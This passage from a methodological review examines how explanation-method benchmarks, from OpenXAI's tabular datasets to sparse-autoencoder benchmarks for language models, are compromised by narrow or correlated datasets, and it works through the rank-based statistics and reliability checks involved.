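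For regression datasets, Sithakoul and colleagues ignored the signs of the attributions, partly because keeping them gave less satisfactory scores for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Ignoring signs is reasonable when only the size of a change matters, but choosing a scoring rule partly by its results makes it harder to treat the scores as an independent test.

### When the metric picks the winner

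The same problem is easier to see with only three methods. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino et al., 2026) tested LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets with 4 to 1,776 features from TabArena, a curated collection. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost model on each dataset, then selected up to five rows per class that all three models classified correctly and up to five that all three got wrong.

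The results were sorted into ten groups by how well the models predicted. The table shows the range of the ten group averages for the correctly classified rows. Lower values are better for every metric except faithfulness, where higher is better.

| Metric | LIME | KernelSHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| Selectivity | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
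| Average sensitivity | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.99 to 1.40 | 0.07 to 0.64 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.13 to 0.63 | 1.34 to 3.08 | 0.70 to 5.89 |

Feature ablation scored best on the faithfulness estimate in every group. Ablation replaces each feature with its average and records the change in output. The faithfulness estimate also changes features, then compares the effects with the attribution, and Pereira and colleagues point out that this similarity can inflate ablation's score. On selectivity, which removes features in order of importance, the three methods were never more than about 0.04 apart within a group. Ablation's large lead on the faithfulness estimate therefore held across groups but did not appear on selectivity, the other measure of faithfulness.

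The sensitivity results, which measure stability, are less clear than the paper suggests. The paper describes LIME as generally the most stable method, but feature ablation had a lower average sensitivity in five of the ten groups. The calculation may also be wrong, because in three groups LIME's maximum sensitivity is slightly lower than its average, which could not happen if both used the same altered rows.

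Scores on some metrics cannot be compared across datasets. The complexity score, which measures how widely an explanation spreads importance, correlated at 0.71 with the number of features. Its highest possible value is the natural logarithm of the number of features, which is 1.4 for 4 features and 7.5 for 1,776. Dividing the score by this maximum, as the BEExAI benchmark does, would put the datasets on one scale. KernelSHAP also used only 200 samples per row on every dataset, which is fewer than one per feature on the largest.

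*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on 8 datasets, using 17 metrics and 4 models that read a document's words, their positions, the page layout and the image together. Only a few methods did consistently well. Occlusion, which hides parts of the input and records the change in output, was the most faithful and interpretable overall.

To compare the methods fairly, they summed the scores within each word or image patch, so that every method explained the same units. They also searched for suitable reference values by replacing between 10 and 80 per cent of these units and measuring how well the model still predicted. These steps remove some differences unrelated to faithfulness, but occlusion still has an advantage on any metric that hides parts of the input, much as feature ablation does on tabular data.

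Saifullah and colleagues judged monotonicity and their version of infidelity unreliable, after finding moderate to strong agreement among several other metrics. But metrics can agree because they all remove features, and a metric that disagrees with them may be measuring something they miss. The judgment therefore does not by itself justify discounting the results for the 53 tabular datasets, where monotonicity and infidelity were the two faithfulness metrics on which Shapley sampling did not dominate.

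### Average ranks and critical differences

Counting first places ignores how a method ranks on the datasets where it doesn't come first. Suppose six methods are compared on ten datasets. Method A comes first on six datasets and last on the other four, so its average rank is 3. Method B comes second on all ten, so its average rank is 2. B has the better average rank even though A has more first places.

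The Friedman test checks whether average ranks differ by more than chance would produce. Researchers rank k methods on each of N datasets, find the average rank Rⱼ of each method, and calculate

Q = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × Σ (Rⱼ − (k + 1)/2)²

If the methods were equally good, each would have an average rank near (k + 1)/2 and Q would be small. Suppose three methods have average ranks of 1.5, 2 and 2.5. With 8 datasets, Q is 4 and the p-value is about 0.14. With 32 datasets, Q is 16 and the p-value is about 0.0003.

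A follow-up called the Nemenyi test identifies which pairs differ. Two methods differ at the 5 per cent level if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference:

CD = q √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

The constant q grows with the number of methods, from 2.34 for three to 3.31 for thirteen. In the example with 32 datasets, the critical difference (CD) is 0.59. The best and worst methods are 1 rank apart, so they differ significantly, but neither differs significantly from the middle one.

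A critical-difference diagram shows this by placing the methods along a line by average rank and drawing a bar over each group of methods whose average ranks do not differ significantly. Here one bar would join the best and middle methods, and another would join the middle and worst. A bar means that the results on these datasets are not enough to tell which method is better, though the methods may still differ in quality.

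The next table applies the formula to four benchmarks, counting each dataset once.

| Benchmark | Methods | Datasets | Critical difference | Largest possible difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira and colleagues | 3 | 32 | 0.59 | 2 |
| Sithakoul and colleagues, networks | 6 | 53 | 1.04 | 5 |
| OpenXAI | 6 | 8 | 2.67 | 5 |
| Saifullah and colleagues | 13 | 8 | 6.45 | 12 |

With 13 methods and 8 datasets, the average ranks of two methods must differ by more than six places for this test to separate them. A method that averaged third place would not differ significantly from one that averaged ninth. Counting each combination of dataset and model as a separate result would lower this critical difference, but results from four models trained on the same documents are not independent.

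With average ranks, the order of two methods can also depend on which other methods are included. Suppose A beats B on three of five datasets, so A has the better average rank when only the two are compared. Now add C and D, which finish behind both on those three datasets but between B and A on the other two. A's average rank is now 2.2 and B's is 1.6, so B ranks better, although no score for A or B has changed. Comparing each pair directly with a Wilcoxon test, and correcting for the number of pairs, avoids this problem.

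Neither test can tell whether a metric is valid. Feature ablation's lead on the faithfulness estimate would probably pass both.

### Can a dataset's properties predict agreement?

If rankings hold on some datasets and not on others, it would help to know in advance which datasets are alike. In *Does Dataset Complexity Matters for Model Explainers?*, Ribeiro, Silva and colleagues (2021) looked for such similarities among 41 two-class datasets from OpenML, a public repository. They trained a random forest and a gradient-boosting model on each dataset and ranked each model's features with six importance tools: CIU, Dalex, ELI5, LOFO, SHAP and Skater. They then calculated the rank correlation between each pair of tools.

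The abstract reports 592 rankings and the main text 492. Since 82 × 6 is 492, the abstract is almost certainly a misprint.

The researchers used a clustering algorithm to group the datasets by 15 properties, including the number of rows, the number of features and the balance between the classes. It produced groups of 21, 17 and 3 datasets, and they dropped the smallest. The groups are not well separated. Their average silhouette score was 0.28, on a scale where distinct clusters score near 1 and overlapping ones near 0. Several properties are also redundant. In a two-class dataset, for example, the share of the larger class determines the share of the smaller one.

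Ribeiro and colleagues call one group of datasets complex and the other simple. Most correlations between explanation tools were low and varied little on the complex group, but they ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive on the simple group. The researchers conclude that complex datasets lead to models with many different explanations.

It is unclear which datasets belong to which result. According to the text, the complex datasets tend to have more features than average, but the list of them includes haberman (3 features), banknote authentication (4) and three versions of the monks problem (6 each). The list of simple datasets includes spambase (57), sonar (60) and ozone level (72). Either the description or the lists must be reversed.

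Chance may partly explain why results differ between datasets. The correlation between two random rankings of d features has a standard deviation of 1/√(d − 1), which is 0.71 for haberman and 0.13 for sonar. With three features, the only possible correlations without ties are −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1. Based on the feature counts on OpenML, the standard deviation for random rankings would be about 0.4 across the datasets on the complex list and 0.2 across those on the simple list.

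The lists seem more likely to be swapped than correct, although the group sizes match the lists as printed. If they are swapped, the wide spread in correlations belongs to the datasets with few features, where chance could produce much of it. If they are correct, the tools showed both strong agreement and strong disagreement on datasets with many features, where chance produces little spread, and consistently low correlations on datasets with few features, where chance produces a lot.

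The researchers note that the correlations did not depend on the number of features. That does not rule out chance, because the number of features changes only the spread of random correlations, not their average. A better check would be to multiply each correlation by √(d − 1), where d is the number of features, to express it in standard deviations of random correlations. A correlation of 0.5 is 0.9 standard deviations above zero with 4 features and 3.7 with 57.

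The study still shows that the six tools often rank the features of the same model differently, partly because they measure different things. LOFO, for instance, measures how much performance drops when a feature is removed, while SHAP averages the feature's contributions to predictions. The study does not show that complexity causes the disagreement, and users cannot predict from it which datasets will produce the same ranking of methods.

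### A new dataset also means a new model

Changing the dataset nearly always means changing the model too, since a model trained on loan applications cannot classify photographs. When an explanation method does worse on the new dataset, the cause may be the data, the model or both. The model alone can change a method's rank, as it did for Integrated Gradients on the two ImageNet networks that Cai and colleagues used.

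In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) varied the model while keeping the data and the explanation method fixed. A hypothesis class is the set of functions that a type of model can represent, such as linear functions or combinations of decision trees. On each of 24 datasets, which had between 4 and 856 features, the study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression, then compared their SHAP rankings on test rows where all five predicted the same class.

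The average rank correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. Across all pairs, 35.4 per cent of the correlations were below 0.5, even though the models agreed on the class.

As with retrained models, these differences do not mean that the explanations are wrong. Two models can both predict "default" but give it probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95. A tree can also represent interactions that a linear model cannot, such as income mattering more for older applicants.

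A smaller comparison added neural networks and a second kind of linear model.

| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Network and network | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Network and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and network | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Two networks agreed with each other only slightly more than a linear model and a tree-based model did. The type of model matters, but for networks the particular training run matters too.

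Thackshanaramana regards another experiment as the strongest evidence. When trained on the same rows, two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, while XGBoost and logistic regression had a correlation of 0.369. Thackshanaramana concludes in the preprint that variation in training explains none of the gap. But if XGBoost kept its default settings, as in the main study, it used every row and feature for each tree, so the seed could change almost nothing. The two runs probably produced the same model, so comparing them gives little evidence about variation in training.

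Agreement fell somewhat as the number of features rose, with a correlation of −0.251. On datasets with more than 50 features, the average agreement between trees and logistic regression was 0.287. Across 24 datasets, a correlation of −0.251 has a p-value of about 0.24. The preprint gives a p-value below 0.001, which must come from treating rows or pairs of models from the same dataset as independent.

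Some of the fall may also come from estimation error. The study computed exact SHAP values for the trees but used KernelSHAP with 1,000 samples for the logistic regression, barely more than one sample per feature on the largest dataset. This sampling was avoidable because the preprint includes a proof of a simple formula for the exact Shapley values of a linear model. At least one other figure needs correcting, since the importance shares printed for a COMPAS example give a rank correlation of about 0.7, not the stated 0.30.

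Separating the effect of the data from that of the model requires several types of model on every dataset, with several training runs of each. The 53-dataset comparison did part of this by explaining both a neural network and an XGBoost model on each dataset. Shapley sampling led on the four removal metrics for both types of model. On monotonicity, it came first on 33 per cent of datasets for the networks, against five competitors, and on over 70 per cent for XGBoost, against two. Both shares are about twice what chance would give, so the change of model may have made less difference than it appears from the raw percentages.

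## Collections of small, similar datasets

A result that holds on eight datasets is better evidence than a result on one, but how much better depends on how similar the eight are. If they all share a property that favours one explanation method, that method can win on all eight because of that property alone.

### The datasets in OpenXAI

OpenXAI has one synthetic dataset and seven tables about real people. Each table has a yes-or-no label, such as whether a borrower repaid.

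| Dataset | Rows | Features | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 7 | Criminal justice |
| Pima diabetes | 768 | 8 | Health |
| Give Me Some Credit | 102,209 | 10 | Lending |
| Adult Income | 45,222 | 13 | Income |
| Framingham heart study | 3,658 | 15 | Health |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 20 (60 after one-hot encoding) | Lending |
| HELOC | 9,871 | 23 | Lending |

These datasets are "simple, low-dimensional" tables, as Agarwal and colleagues write in an appendix defending their choice. They also call the datasets "highly diverse" in domain, size, dimensionality, class balance and feature type, but that description fits less well. The largest dataset has 133 times as many rows as the smallest, but OpenXAI explains at most 1,000 rows of each, so most of the extra rows only help to train the model. The number of features, which affects both chance agreement and how much computation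 explanations need, varies by a factor of just 3.3, and only HELOC has balanced classes.

Agarwal and colleagues chose simple tables deliberately. They argue that people most need explanations for high-stakes decisions about loans, bail and medical treatment, and that the data for such decisions are mostly tables. They also point out that nobody clearly understands which methods do well even on simple tables, and they wanted to learn more about that before moving on to images and text. Starting with simple tables is sensible, but it doesn't make the results apply to more complicated data. High-stakes tables can also be larger than these. The fraud model, for example, used a table with 111 features.

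The two health datasets are later additions, and Agarwal and colleagues report "similar insights" on them. This is some evidence that the results on loan data also hold for small medical tables. It is little evidence about other kinds of data, which the researchers planned to add in the next release.

### How collections become narrow

A dataset can stay popular because it is already popular, whether or not it is informative. Agarwal and colleagues say they "follow suit" in using these datasets because recent papers at three major conferences had used them. Reusing a dataset makes new results comparable with old ones, but it also makes later papers more likely to use it. Developers of new methods may also have seen how existing methods behave on COMPAS or Adult Income and adjusted their own accordingly. Good results on those datasets would then overstate how well the new methods do elsewhere.

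OpenXAI users can load one of its eight datasets with a trained model in a few lines of code, which makes experiments easy to reproduce but also makes these datasets the obvious ones to use. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners why they had chosen an explanation method. Ease of implementation or documentation was cited by 53 per cent and popularity by 47 per cent, but rigorous research by only 29 per cent. Convenience and popularity probably influence the choice of dataset too.

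Explanation research covers images and text as well as tables. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from 2023 and 2024, and found applications to images in 46 per cent and to language in 26 per cent. A single benchmark can still cover only one of these data types, because each needs different software and researchers usually start with one.

Shared preprocessing can make datasets more alike. OpenXAI scales every feature to between 0 and 1, trains networks with the same hidden layers on every dataset, and runs each explanation method with the same settings. If SHAP's reference value is zero, as its scores suggest, SHAP always compares a row with one in which every feature has its minimum value. Any error this causes will recur on all eight datasets, so adding another loan table would not reveal it.

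Copying older collections can also preserve their weaknesses. In *SelectArena*, Schäfer, Matus and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for feature selection, the task of choosing which columns a model should use. They checked the datasets in 20 earlier feature-selection benchmarks against their own criteria for real-world tables. By their count, only 30 of 193 datasets passed, and ten of the benchmarks had none that passed. Some datasets failed for reasons that need not matter in a benchmark of explanations, such as being synthetic or consisting of images, but the low share still suggests that earlier use is poor evidence of a dataset's quality.

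### The effective number of datasets

Suppose researchers compare two explanation methods on m datasets and record the difference between their scores on each. Across datasets in general, this difference has a variance of s². Let r be the correlation between the results on any two datasets in the collection. A positive r means that the two results tend to miss the general average in the same direction. The average over the collection then has a variance of

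s²(1 + (m − 1)r) / m

With independent datasets, it would be s²/m. The collection is therefore worth

m_eff = m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent datasets. Eight datasets with r = 0.5 count as 8/4.5, or about 1.8.

| Datasets | Worth at r = 0.02 | Worth at r = 0.1 | Worth at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.0 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 25.3 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 40.2 | 9.6 | 2.0 |

The effective number of datasets cannot exceed 1/r. At r = 0.5, going from 8 datasets to 200 adds only a fraction of the information that one independent dataset would.

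Similar datasets also make a result look more certain than it is. Because their results miss the average in the same direction, they lie close together, with an expected variance of only s²(1 − r). A researcher who calculates a standard error from this spread, as if the datasets were independent, gets a figure that is too small by a factor of

√((1 + (m − 1)r) / (1 − r))

If results on eight datasets have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.5, the standard error calculated by assuming independence has to be multiplied by 3. On OpenXAI's neural networks, LIME's average lead over SHAP on the prediction gap was 0.040, with a standard error of 0.018 if the datasets are independent. At r = 0.5, the standard error would be about 0.055, which is larger than the lead.

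### Why the correlation is rarely known

Results from one family of similar datasets cannot reveal r. An error that they all share moves every result by the same amount, so it looks exactly like a real difference between the methods. Estimating r requires several families, such as loan tables, medical tables and photographs, with more than one dataset in at least some of them. If V_b is the variance between family averages and V_w is the variance between datasets in the same family, the correlation between two datasets in one family is

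r = V_b / (V_b + V_w)

OpenXAI's published scores allow a rough estimate of r. Three of the real datasets form a lending family and two form a health family, while Adult Income and COMPAS each stand alone. With this grouping, a standard analysis of variance gives an r of about 0.85 for LIME's lead over SHAP on the neural networks. But leaving out Adult Income, where the lead is by far the largest, reduces the estimate to zero, so seven datasets are too few to estimate r reliably.

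Subject matter may also be a poor way to define a family. For the neural network, each dataset has six average prediction gaps, one per explanation method. HELOC and German Credit are both about loans, but their gaps have a correlation of −0.93. HELOC's gaps have a correlation of 1.00 with those for Adult Income, which is not about loans. The negative correlation may be partly noise, because the German Credit gaps differ from each other by at most 0.012 and each has a standard error of about 0.004. German Credit is also the only dataset in the collection with extra columns from one-hot encoding, which may affect the gaps more than its subject does.

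These correlations between sets of scores are not estimates of r. Scores on HELOC and Adult Income could agree because the same ranking of methods holds on most data, or because the two datasets have something unusual in common. Only results on other kinds of data can show which explanation is right. r also depends on the metric and the pair of methods. Six methods make 15 pairs, so a benchmark with several metrics would need dozens of estimates.

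When r is unknown, researchers can report how large it would have to be to change their conclusion. For example, a lead of four standard errors on eight datasets, calculated as if the datasets were independent, shrinks to two standard errors when r reaches 0.27. Readers can then judge whether the datasets seem more alike than that.

### When a narrow collection is the right choice

The effective number above is for claims about data in general. A bank that wants to explain its credit models does not need to know how the methods perform on photographs. For the bank, whatever loan tables have in common is part of the answer, so the variance that remains is

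s²(1 − r) / m

With eight loan tables and r = 0.5, the standard error is 0.25s for a claim about loan tables and 0.75s for a claim about data in general. All eight tables count towards the bank's question, but for the general claim they are equivalent to only 1.8 independent datasets. If the bank can use only eight datasets, replacing a loan table with a set of photographs would make its answer worse.

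OpenXAI is too narrow to support general claims, and only three of its real datasets concern lending, which is very few for a bank. A bank would do better to use its own records from different products, regions and years. These should differ in the ways its future data are likely to differ, such as the number of columns and how strongly they correlate.

The test should also match what the bank will do with the explanations. If staff will use them to find errors in a model, the bank could plant errors and measure how many the staff find with each explanation method. Such tests are rare. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at major conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers relied only on examples that looked convincing. Another 22 per cent included a study with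 users, and 23 per cent of those studies, or about 16 of the 312 papers, involved experts in the relevant field.

### Choosing datasets by their properties

Researchers who want a general result need datasets that differ in ways likely to affect the ranking of methods. Schäfer and colleagues collected 368 candidate datasets from 73 articles, including some on explainable AI, and kept 71. Their criteria included at least 10 features, real-world data and a prediction task that raised no ethical concerns. COMPAS and Pima diabetes have too few features to qualify. The minimum of 10 makes sense for explanations too, because lists of top features overlap heavily by chance when a dataset has very few features.

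The other two requirements fit explanation benchmarks less well. Excluding synthetic data removes most datasets with known answers. Excluding ethically sensitive tasks could remove COMPAS, which OpenXAI uses to predict which defendants are likely to commit a violent crime. But people often want explanations of such models to find out whether they rely on race or gender, so a benchmark meant for these audits should include some sensitive data.

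Wider tables help only if they have enough rows. Schäfer and colleagues ran 15 selection methods on resampled versions of each dataset. Most methods chose similar features each time when there were many rows per feature, but their choices became less stable as that ratio fell. A benchmark that adds wide tables should therefore report rows per feature as well as the number of features, and train several models on tables where the ratio is low.

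Another way to widen a table is to add columns of random noise. Schäfer and colleagues did this to test whether selection methods preferred the original features, and the same test could partly check whether explanations are correct. If half the columns are noise, a random list of features will be half original on average, and a good explanation should list a much higher share. It may still list some noise columns, because the model may have learned to use them. Adding noise does not change the relationships among the original features, so it would not make eight similar tables more varied.

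When a collection does cover different kinds of data, an overall average can hide the differences between them. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem for prediction models in *MultiTab*. They trained 13 models on 196 tables and reported separate results for tables with low and high values of properties such as number of rows, class balance and correlation between features. Neural networks that compare each row with similar rows had the lowest error overall. But boosted trees did best on tables whose categorical features had many possible values, and networks that model relationships between features did best when the features were weakly correlated.

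The MultiTab thresholds make the gaps in OpenXAI easy to see:

| Property | Group | MultiTab datasets | OpenXAI real datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Two classes | 68 | 7 |
| Label | More than two classes | 60 | 0 |
| Label | Number | 68 | 0 |
| Rows | Fewer than 1,000 | 62 | 1 |
| Rows | More than 10,000 | 68 | 2 |
| Features divided by rows | Below 0.002 | 64 | 3 |
| Features divided by rows | Above 0.02 | 61 | 0 |

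German Credit would move into the last group if its 60 one-hot columns counted as separate features. The groupings by number of rows and by ratio of features to rows leave out datasets with middle values.

Reporting results by group has its own problems. Small tables tend to have more features per row, so a difference that seems to come from size may come from that ratio instead. With 24 groups, as in MultiTab, some methods will stand out by chance. The two-sided Wilcoxon test cannot reach the 5 per cent level with fewer than six datasets, so a collection of eight is too small to test two groups separately.

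Lee and colleagues' method of combining results would also need to change for explanation methods. They rescale the errors on each dataset so that the best model gets 0 and the worst gets 1. If two explanation methods scored 0.994 and 0.995, rescaling would turn a trivial difference into the largest possible one. Measuring each method's improvement over random attributions would avoid that.

It is also unclear which dataset properties matter for explanation methods. The properties that change the ranking of prediction models may differ from those that change the ranking of explanations, and the earlier attempt to relate dataset complexity to agreement between explanations was inconclusive. For now, the best candidates are properties known to affect the metrics, such as the number of features, sparsity and correlation.

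### Replacing three of eight datasets

Suppose that every pair of OpenXAI's eight datasets has a correlation of 0.5, and that researchers want a more general benchmark but can use only eight datasets. Pima diabetes and COMPAS are good candidates to drop because they have the fewest features, and Pima also has very few test rows. The researchers could also drop Give Me Some Credit, which has the fewest features of the three lending tables. They then replace these three with a gene-expression table with thousands of columns, a collection of documents with sparse word counts, and photographs with pasted objects.

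When the correlations differ between pairs, the effective number is

m_eff = m² / Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ

where the sum covers every ordered pair of datasets, and each dataset has a correlation of 1 with itself. If the three new datasets are uncorrelated with each other and with the rest, the sum is 18 and the collection is worth 64/18, or about 3.6 datasets. The new datasets may still share something with the old ones, such as the settings of the explanation methods. The table therefore includes a case where every pair with a new dataset in it has a correlation of 0.2.

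| Collection | Worth in independent datasets |
|---|---|
| Eight similar datasets | 1.8 |
| Five of them, with no replacements | 1.7 |
| Five and three new ones, correlation 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Five and three new ones, correlation 0 | 3.6 |

Dropping three similar datasets loses almost nothing, and replacing them can at best double the effective number of datasets. Dropping COMPAS and Pima does, however, remove two datasets small enough for computing exact Shapley values. The researchers could keep both for checking software and leave them out of the ranking.

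Suppose method A led method B by 0.04 on each of the original eight datasets. In the new collection, A still leads by 0.04 on the five that remain but trails by 0.03 on each of the three new ones. A's average lead falls to 0.014, and publishing only that number would suggest the methods are nearly equal everywhere. Reporting that A did better on the small tables and B on the rest would be more useful. The evidence for B is still weak, because if the two methods were equally good, B would win all three new datasets one time in eight. The next datasets to add would therefore be more gene tables, documents and photographs.

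## Datasets for comparing methods that look inside language models

The methods so far explain a prediction by scoring its inputs, while others explain what happens inside the model. A language model turns a text into lists of numbers, called activations, and updates them layer by layer before it predicts the next word. Researchers want to know what these activations represent and which parts of the network produce a given answer. A loan table comes with columns to score, but nobody has a list of the concepts inside a language model, so a method often has to propose its own units first.

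A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's activations to predict a label, such as whether a text is in French. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns without labels. It rewrites an activation x as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

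x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Researchers call the entries of z latents. Training moves the reconstruction x̂ closer to x while keeping nearly all the latents at zero. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Circuit finding searches for the small set of components, and the connections between them, that performs one task.

### Texts, prompt pairs and built networks

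Labelled texts are the simplest kind of data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses 113 tasks with yes-or-no labels. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) has eight metrics for sparse autoencoders, several of which need labelled texts. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses texts about 500 concepts, written by a language model.

A prompt pair consists of two texts that differ in one fact. RAVEL, one of the metrics in SAEBench, uses sentences about cities such as Paris and Tokyo. Researchers copy the values of selected latents from the Tokyo sentence into the Paris sentence. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

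With prompt pairs, the reference values come from another real sentence instead of an arbitrary zero or average, but mixing the two sentences may still produce activations that no real text would.

Researchers can also build networks with a known mechanism, much like the hand-built networks for input attribution. *InterpBench* (2024) contains 86 of these. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares methods on existing language models, with one track for finding circuits and another for locating variables a model uses in a task.

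| Benchmark | Data | Amount | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Labelled texts | 113 tasks, up to 1,024 training texts each | Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Labelled texts and prompt pairs | 35 probing tasks, 4,000 training texts each | Mainly Gemma-2-2B |
| Wu and colleagues | Texts written for the benchmark | 500 concepts, 144 training texts each | Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B |
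| Mueller and colleagues | Tasks with a circuit or variable to find | 4 tasks | 5 models |
| *InterpBench* | Networks with a known circuit | 86 networks | Very small transformers |

### 113 tasks on one language model

Kantamneni and colleagues could vary the data while keeping the network the same, because a language model, unlike a model trained on one table, can process all 113 text datasets.

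The researchers gave the SAE probes 16 or 128 latents, choosing those whose average values differed most between the two classes. The competing probes used the full activations and included logistic regression, boosted trees and a small neural network. For each task, they selected the probe with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its score on test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. Comparing the two results measures what SAEs add for someone who already has good alternatives, and selecting on validation data keeps researchers from choosing the winner after seeing the test scores.

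With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers then made the data harder in four ways.

| Difficulty | Range | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Few training texts | 2 to 1,024 texts | No meaningful gain from adding SAE probes |
| Unbalanced classes | 5 to 95 per cent positive | No meaningful gain from adding SAE probes |
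| Wrong training labels | 0 to 50 per cent reversed | Logistic regression better on average |
| Test texts unlike the training texts | 8 tasks | Logistic regression usually better |

The last two rows compare logistic regression directly with one SAE probe, because the best probe can't be chosen fairly using validation data that has wrong labels or texts that differ from the test texts. The number of examples and the class balance made little difference to the average ranking, although SAE probes won on some individual tasks.

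The choice of task and baseline mattered more. Kantamneni and colleagues discuss an earlier report, based on a single dataset, that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. In their own comparison, SAE probes that read only the last token of each text beat the baseline 2.2 per cent of the time. The share was 19.6 per cent when the SAE probes could use the whole text but the baseline could not, and it fell to 8.7 per cent after the researchers gave the baseline a good way to use the whole text too.

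The paper describes this comparison as covering 60 datasets, but none of these percentages is possible with 60. They match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. If the total was 46, five of the nine apparent wins came from a weak baseline, and a study with only one dataset could easily have used one of those five datasets.

Many of the 113 tasks are also similar to each other. They come from 27 sources, two of which supply 53 tasks, and 21 tasks are named after two-word phrases such as "living room" and "credit card". If results on tasks from the same source have a correlation of 0.5 and all others are uncorrelated, the effective number of datasets is about 14, which is still far better than one.

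### A narrow prompt template

The "living room" task, in which a probe must detect whether an English text contains that phrase, shows what can go wrong when all the texts are alike. Kantamneni and colleagues found a single latent that did this with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when they translated the test texts into French. They then translated the phrase itself into 15 languages, and the latent was most active on the English version and completely inactive on the French one.

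A latent for the idea of a living room and a latent for two English words would both score near 1 on a test with only English texts. Adding more English texts would do little to distinguish these two interpretations, because the likelihood ratio between them would stay close to 1.

A circuit can pass a narrow test for the wrong reason too. Suppose every prompt follows the pattern "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". A researcher finds a component that supplies the name. It might copy whichever name comes first or the name that appears only once, and both rules give "Mary" on every prompt.

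Reversing the opening names produces the prompt "John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a drink to". The correct answer is still "Mary", but a component that copies the first name now gives "John".

| Prompts | Correct if it copies the first name | Correct if it copies the unrepeated name |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in the original order | 100% | 100% |
| 10,000 in the original order | 100% | 100% |
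| 800 original, 200 reversed | 80% | 100% |
| 500 original, 500 reversed | 50% | 100% |

Reversing 200 of the original 1,000 prompts distinguishes between the two rules, whereas adding 9,000 prompts with new names but the same pattern does not. Ruling out other shortcuts would require other paraphrases.

Labelled texts can contain unintended shortcuts. In a task of distinguishing human-written from AI-written texts, one latent reached an AUROC of 0.82, yet it was active mostly on punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues traced this to the last character, which was more often a full stop in the AI texts and a space in the human texts. The latent helped them find the flaw, but they could also find it by applying an ordinary probe to other text and looking at where its score was highest.

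### SAEBench and the noise in its metrics

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, and the best design depended on the metric. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow concepts in a nested dictionary, led on five of the eight metrics at typical levels of sparsity, but several other designs reconstructed the activations better. The oldest design, ReLU, was worst at reconstruction, but versions with more than 200 active latents did best when a probe could use only one latent.

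Some of these metrics use very little data. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) draws on two datasets, with four pairs of classes from each. In one pair, researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so it learns gender as well as profession. They then set the latents most associated with gender to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set:

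SCR = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (best accuracy − accuracy before)

The score is the rise in accuracy divided by the gap between the starting accuracy and that of a classifier trained on unbiased data. If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.72 and the classifier trained on unbiased data reaches 0.90, the score is 0.12/0.30, or 0.4.

Matryoshka SAEs had a clear lead on SCR with Gemma-2-2B but not with the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents professions and demographics only weakly. If so, the same texts can be informative with one language model but not with another, because an SAE cannot isolate a concept that the activations barely contain.

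Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the metrics themselves. He scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be chance. If the five scores have a standard deviation of s, the threshold is

smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

The factor 2.776 comes from the t-distribution and allows for the fact that five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

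Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known directions. Each SAE's true quality is measured by how closely its dictionary matches those directions, and a valid metric should rank the SAEs in much the same order. The table includes targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which removes the latents tied to one class, such as dentists, and checks whether this harms the classifier for dentists more than the classifiers for other professions.

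| Metric | Score on a Gemma-2-2B SAE | Smallest reliable difference | Rank correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.039 | 0.60 |

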